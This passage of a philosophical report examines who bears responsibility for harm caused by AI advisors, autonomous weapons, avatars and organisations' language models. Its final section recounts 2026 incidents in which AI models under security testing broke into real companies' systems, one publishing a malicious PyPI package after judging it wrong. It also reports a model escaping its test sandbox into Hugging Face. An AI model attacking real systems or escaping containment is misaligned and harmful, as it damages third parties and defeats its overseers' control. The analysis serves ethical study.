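The text of the paper is also more flexible than the code. The four authors allow that someone may be only partly responsible, and that a normal adult may fail to meet the conditions on a particular occasion. They offer no formula for such cases and call the conditions rules of thumb. If Adam had phoned the hospital once, got no answer and given up, he would be less to blame than if he had never tried, but the code can only return a yes or a no. The authors concede that it represents the order of the conditions but not their weight, and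 suggest that programmers could extend it.

Kasar, whom PhilPeople lists as a doctoral student at Central European University in Vienna, rejects talk of responsibility gaps. *There is a problem, but not a responsibility gap* (2025) treats harm of this kind as a problem of attributing moral responsibility for unintentional actions. This fits Adam's case well, because in the unlucky and careless versions he meant to stop treating a man who would never wake up and did not mean to end the life of one who would recover. People judged unintentional harm long before AI, and asking whether the person took reasonable care is a good way to assess careless Adam.

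Kasar's approach helps less with the unlucky version, because careful people also cause harm unintentionally, and calling the death unintentional does not identify anyone to blame. It makes the case seem less novel, since a faulty blood test could have misled Adam in the same way. But that suggests the gap is old, and Matthias already accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault.

### Whom people follow and whom they blame

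*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports on how readily people accept moral advice from a machine. In December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answer changed with the wording of the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed the advice to participants, who then judged whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The 767 participants in the analysis tended to move towards whichever advice they had read, even if they knew that it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. A ChatGPT user could have discovered the inconsistency by asking again, so one who relies on a single answer is closer to careless Adam than to unlucky Adam.

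*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as expert advice did, although some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were harder to shift. Sebastian Krügel's talk *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* describes online studies closer to Adam's situation, with choices about hiring, organ donation and criminal prosecution. A human or AI adviser told participants that the less ethical option was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants followed the AI about as readily as the human.

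The four authors cite a study in which people preferred human discretion to algorithms for morally charged decisions. That preference evidently does not stop people from following a machine's advice once they have it. Still, the participants in the trolley experiment earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work, so they had far less reason to check the advice than a son deciding whether his father lives.

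*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same task, but ascribed more responsibility for future conduct to the humans. They expected AI systems and humans to justify their decisions, even when they only gave advice. So people seem to want answerability from advisors too, but a machine that can generate a justification does not necessarily answer for the harm as a person would.

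Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* covers research by Bahador Bahrami, Ophelia Deroy and colleagues in which 940 participants judged drivers who used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation aid. Participants described the AI assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible, more so when the driver avoided a crash than when they had one. The result was the same whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated the steering wheel, so fluent language does not explain it.

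None of this shows that machines deserve blame. If the four authors are right, many participants were mistaken, and their mistake could benefit careless Adam, because people who blame the app may ask less about why he never phoned the hospital. The amount of blame also depends on who is judging. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University study, people with more positive attitudes towards AI blamed the advisor less.

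## Who is responsible for weapons, avatars and AI agents

The 2022 paper's argument that Adam is responsible for what he did relies on the fact that he could have ignored the app's advice. Many newer systems act without human approval. A military drone may pick its own target, and an AI agent may work for hours before a person checks anything it has done. If nobody approves the harmful act, the case for human responsibility has to rest on an earlier decision, such as the order to launch the drone.

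### The person who gave the order

PressOne interviewed Vică about AI and the soul in April 2026 (*Sufletul AI-ului*, 2026). The interviewer raised the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision in war. Vică replied that responsibility is much clearer in the military and should lie with whoever gave the order. He argued that the machine's decision on the battlefield may be the cause of terrible destruction and death, but the order is the reason for them. He expects army leaders, rather than drones or the engineers who built them, to stand before future Nuremberg tribunals.

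The distinction between cause and reason is consistent with the 2022 paper, which treats the machine as an instrument for a purpose that people set. Under this distinction, a general who orders an atrocity cannot shift the blame to the drone, because the drone had no purpose of its own in killing anyone.

The comparison with Nuremberg protects engineers less than Vică suggests. Under the tribunal's charter, subordinates could not escape responsibility by citing a superior's order, and later trials in the city convicted industrialists of plunder and using slave labour. Even if a general is responsible for ordering a drone's use, an engineer who certified it knowing that it could not recognise a surrender would share the blame for the deaths that followed.

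### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it would be unfair to blame a commander for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for its own reasons, such as to avoid guarding prisoners or to avenge destroyed robots, not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

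According to Sparrow, an agent is autonomous if its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends. Nobody else is responsible for what such an agent does, so the more autonomy a weapon has, the weaker the case for blaming its programmers or the officer who sent it. Sparrow also finds it hard to see how we could hold the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to such weapons.

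*If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* recounts Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A commander sends armed children to attack an enemy position, and they shoot civilians instead. The commander did not choose the victims, and the children are too young to bear full responsibility. Yet we rightly blame commanders for sending children into battle, even if the children never fire a shot. A commander could likewise be to blame for using a weapon that nobody can control, whatever it does.

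Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible and concludes that using them would be unethical. Vică looks at the order to determine who is responsible, whereas Sparrow thinks the lack of a responsible person is a reason not to give it.

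Having a person approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, and Sparrow reports that the manager of a US Army robotics programme insisted a person always would. But Sparrow expects people to be removed from the decision as battles get faster. Even before then, an operator with one second to approve a strike would have little real control over it.

### A lawful order and a mistaken drone

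Johannes Himmelreich's version of the example makes responsibility harder to assign. Da Silva (2024) quotes it in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, because it misidentifies them as legitimate targets.

Vică holds the commander responsible because she gave the order. But her order to attack legitimate targets gave no reason to bomb these soldiers. It explains why an armed drone was in the area, but not why these particular people died. Vică's answer works best for a criminal order, because a general who orders the bombing of prisoners is responsible whether a pilot or a drone carries it out.

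Sparrow's argument does not fit the case of Himmelreich's drone well either. Sparrow's aircraft chose its victims knowingly and for its own ends, whereas the drone made a mistake while pursuing the commander's ends. If machines have no ends of their own, as the four authors hold, no existing weapon is autonomous in the sense that would relieve the commander of responsibility. She could still use the excuse Matthias described, that she could neither foresee nor prevent what the machine did. So the argument that machines are not moral agents rules out the responsibility gap Sparrow described, but not the one Matthias described.

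Whether the commander's excuse succeeds depends on what she could have known. Suppose tests had shown that the drone misreads one surrender in twenty, and she sent it to a front where enemy soldiers were surrendering in large numbers. She took an unjustifiable risk and deserves blame for the deaths, though she did not intend them. Suppose instead that the error had never appeared in ten thousand trials, and human pilots make it more often. Sending the drone was then reasonable, and her excuse is as good as Adam's in the case where faulty software misled him.

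Himmelreich argues that commanders can control such weapons enough to be responsible for what the weapons do. Da Silva finds arguments like this compelling but thinks they rest on contested empirical claims. The two versions of the test results show why the facts matter.

Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes they did not order. This doctrine of command responsibility applies if a commander knew or should have known about crimes by forces under her effective control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers avoidable ignorance, which the code in the 2022 paper did not. Oimann's *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps in LAWS* (2024) examines whether the doctrine could apply to lethal autonomous weapons, even though it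 was designed for relations between people.

The doctrine is hard to apply to a drone for two reasons. A commander controls soldiers partly through discipline, which does not work on a drone, though she can limit where it flies and ground it at once. More seriously, the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so even a human pilot who honestly mistook the soldiers for a legitimate target would normally not have committed one. To convict the commander, a court would therefore have to extend the doctrine or find that her own recklessness was a crime.

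Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the chain of command can solve the problem because it distributes responsibility among people at different levels. This improves on looking only at the person who gave the last order, since the fault may lie with the general who approved the drone for use near the front, or with the official who bought it after inadequate tests. But if all of them acted reasonably, there is no one further up the chain to blame.

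In that case, someone might still take on the duties of a responsible person. Da Silva considers a gap filled when we can properly ask someone who is not fully responsible to do what responsibility normally requires, such as apologising or paying compensation. He would ask this only where the gap is unavoidable or there are good reasons to allow it. An army that can easily keep its drones away from surrendering troops should do so rather than plan to apologise afterwards.

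### Agency without responsibility

PressOne also asked whether AI is an advanced tool or an entity. Vică rejected both descriptions. He called AI a distributed and incomplete system and said that no technology is just a tool. He thinks the most important new problem AI creates is a kind of agency that lacks intelligence situated in the world, genuine intentions or motives, and responsibility. PressOne defines "agency" in an editor's note as the capacity to pursue goals and act instrumentally to achieve them.

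"Agency" has a weaker meaning in the interview than in the 2022 paper, which explains the apparent conflict between them. The paper required an agent to act on its own will and intention, and argued that an artificial moral advisor fails even the conditions for being an agent. Vică says that AI has no genuine intentions, so a drone that changes course to reach its target has agency in the interview's sense but not in the paper's. He can therefore still conclude that responsibility remains fundamentally human.

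*Instrumental Robots* (2020) calls systems that act on their own to a significant degree "minimal agents", and describes how some philosophers argue from this idea to a responsibility gap. Vică agrees with them that the machine is not responsible, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

Even this limited kind of agency makes the gap harder to deny. Someone who uses a hammer does the deed themselves, but an AI system that chooses its own means is more like a person to whom we have delegated a task. Before we blame people for what their delegates do, we ask whether they chose a suitable delegate and supervised it properly.

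### Avatars and proxy gaps

Delegation is also central to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025), which is about avatars that use generative AI to represent a real person, on a screen or as a robot. The person operates the avatar some of the time, and it runs unsupervised the rest of the time. Vică works on the same research project but did not write this paper. CORDIS lists his own publications from the project, including one with Voinea and Tenzin Wangmo on paternalistic AI in the care of older people.

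Constantinescu argues that such avatars open "proxy gaps", where nobody is morally responsible for what an avatar does because a language model shapes how it represents its user. One reason, which the philosopher Paula Sweeney had already pointed out, is that nobody really knows whether an avatar will decide as its user would in a new situation. Constantinescu adds that nobody really controls what the avatar does.

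She traces the loss of control to what she calls the proxy-control paradox, in which users must give up control over the process to gain more control over the outcome. A lecturer can use an avatar to speak to students in a language she doesn't know, but she cannot choose the words or check them as they come out.

People may blame the user anyway. After a plane crash, investigators find out whether the pilot made a mistake or the autopilot failed, but an avatar looks and sounds like its user, so observers may not think to investigate. Constantinescu cites an experiment by Laura Aymerich-Franch and colleagues in which a robot avatar verbally abused someone in the participant's voice, without the participant's input. Participants felt guilty and felt the need to apologise. Like Williams's lorry driver, they might owe an apology without deserving blame.

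Constantinescu thinks it is fair to hold users responsible if they meet four conditions:

- **Understanding:** they know that the AI will often take over their words and movements, and they agree to this.
- **Personalisation:** the system has learned from their own data, with any further data closely matched to it, and they were free to choose another system.
- **Veto:** they can stop the avatar from doing something they disagree with.
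- **Outcome:** the avatar really does give them more control over the result, works properly, and comes with an honest account of its risks.

An avatar's fast actions are hard to veto. Constantinescu imagines an avatar that dodges a bullet before its user has time to react, let alone veto the move. She replies that users need not control every movement, as long as they decide at the start and at certain later steps how much to delegate. Such a user is more like a commander who sets the terms of a mission than like Adam, who approved a particular decision.

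The personalisation condition seems too generous to users. If a diplomat knows her avatar has learned only from generic data and still sends it to a delicate negotiation, its generic training is a reason to blame her for using it. Constantinescu gives a good example from the 1987 White House summit, where Ronald Reagan said that he and Mikhail Gorbachev were meeting as "adversaries". The interpreter chose the Russian word for "competitors", because the literal translation would have sounded much more hostile. An avatar might translate the word literally and give offence without malfunctioning. The diplomat could foresee that kind of failure even if she could not predict the particular word.

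When users do not meet the conditions, the organisation that built or deployed the avatar may be to blame. But if no agent qualifies, Constantinescu accepts that there is a genuine gap. She cites the 2022 paper, which she co-wrote, for the capacities that responsibility requires, and uses much the same requirements to show how a gap can arise. Her conditions would also excuse some commanders who would be responsible under Vică's answer, such as one who cannot recall a drone after launching it and whose superiors gave her no choice of equipment.

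### Organisations that use language models

It is obvious whom to blame first for what an avatar does, but dozens of people may share the blame for what an organisation does. According to PhilPeople's summary of *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* (2025), Constantinescu and Kaptein argue that the widespread use of language models worsens this problem of many hands. They use a business ethics approach to examine how to distribute responsibility among many agents at many levels, with many interactions between them.

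Suppose an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has missed the deadline for a claim, and an employee confirms it without checking. The people involved include the model's developers, the firm that adapted it for insurers, the employee and her managers. The employee's excuse is that she had two minutes for each case and her managers had told her to trust the chatbot. Responsibility seems to disappear if we look only at her, but looking at how she and her managers interacted shows that the managers created her excuse and are responsible for doing so.

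In earlier work, Constantinescu and Kaptein rejected the assumption that more responsibility for a company must mean less for its members. The insurer's managers can therefore be fully to blame for the two-minute limit while the employee is still partly to blame, for instance if she noticed the wrong date and said nothing.

In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda makes the stronger claim that responsibility gaps from AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to questions about collective agency. This is plausible for the insurer, where the technology adds contributors to a familiar confusion over who is responsible. It is less helpful for the drone whose fault never appeared in ten thousand trials, because the difficulty would remain even if one person had built, tested and launched the drone.

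### When Claude models broke into real systems

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. That September, Anthropic analysed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. However, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

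The models responded differently to the real systems they found:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued.
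- An internal research model broke into real systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The four authors have not applied their test to these incidents, so the application here is this report's own. Whether the models meet the causation condition depends on how we read it. The models chose their targets and carried out the attacks, but Anthropic gave them their purpose, which makes them instruments on the 2022 paper's reading.

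The freedom condition is similar. Nobody threatened the models, and the research model's decision to stop might suggest that it was free to do otherwise, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident. Even an ability to stop does not show that a system has a will of its own.

The knowledge condition is more complicated. The models had received false information, which at first would excuse a person too, but we would not excuse a person who ignored as many warnings as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. In July Anthropic accepted that the models had believed this, but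 by September it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had written. When its researchers made the evidence of a real environment clearer, Mythos 5 behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Mythos 5 reached a correct moral judgement when it deliberated, but did not act on it. The four authors could take this as evidence that it lacks phronesis. But people also talk themselves into doing wrong, and we blame them because they were capable of judging better. The incident alone cannot show that the model lacks that capacity, so the argument that it is not responsible has to rest on the authors' broader claims about desire and moral experience.

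The people who ran the tests clearly meet three of the conditions, since they started the tests, acted without coercion and could judge the risks. Only their knowledge is in doubt, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about the open connection until July, months after the first incident. But Anthropic acknowledges that the two organisations could have checked the internet access beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. They were telling powerful models to attack things, without the usual safeguards, so they could have seen that an open connection would be dangerous even without foreseeing a malicious Python package. Their ignorance was avoidable, like that of the Adam who never phoned the hospital, so there is no culpability gap for the two organisations.

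It is harder to say which individuals were at fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the connection stayed open because of a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Perhaps each side reasonably thought the other had closed it. Constantinescu and Kaptein's emphasis on interactions helps explain how both organisations can be responsible for failing to agree on who would check, even if no engineer did a bad job.

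Under Vică's principle, responsibility would fall on Anthropic, which gave the instruction to attack. But Anthropic told the models to attack a fictional target, just as the drone commander ordered attacks on legitimate ones. Anthropic is responsible mainly because it did not make sure that the models could reach only the fictional target. In keeping with a "blameless" style of review, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepted prospective responsibility for preventing another incident, but left open who deserves blame for these.

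An incident at OpenAI earlier that July comes closer to a responsibility gap. Its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could not have fixed the flaw beforehand, though it might have foreseen that its models would look for one. Developers who run similar tests now know that a model can escape this way, so they would have a much weaker excuse.
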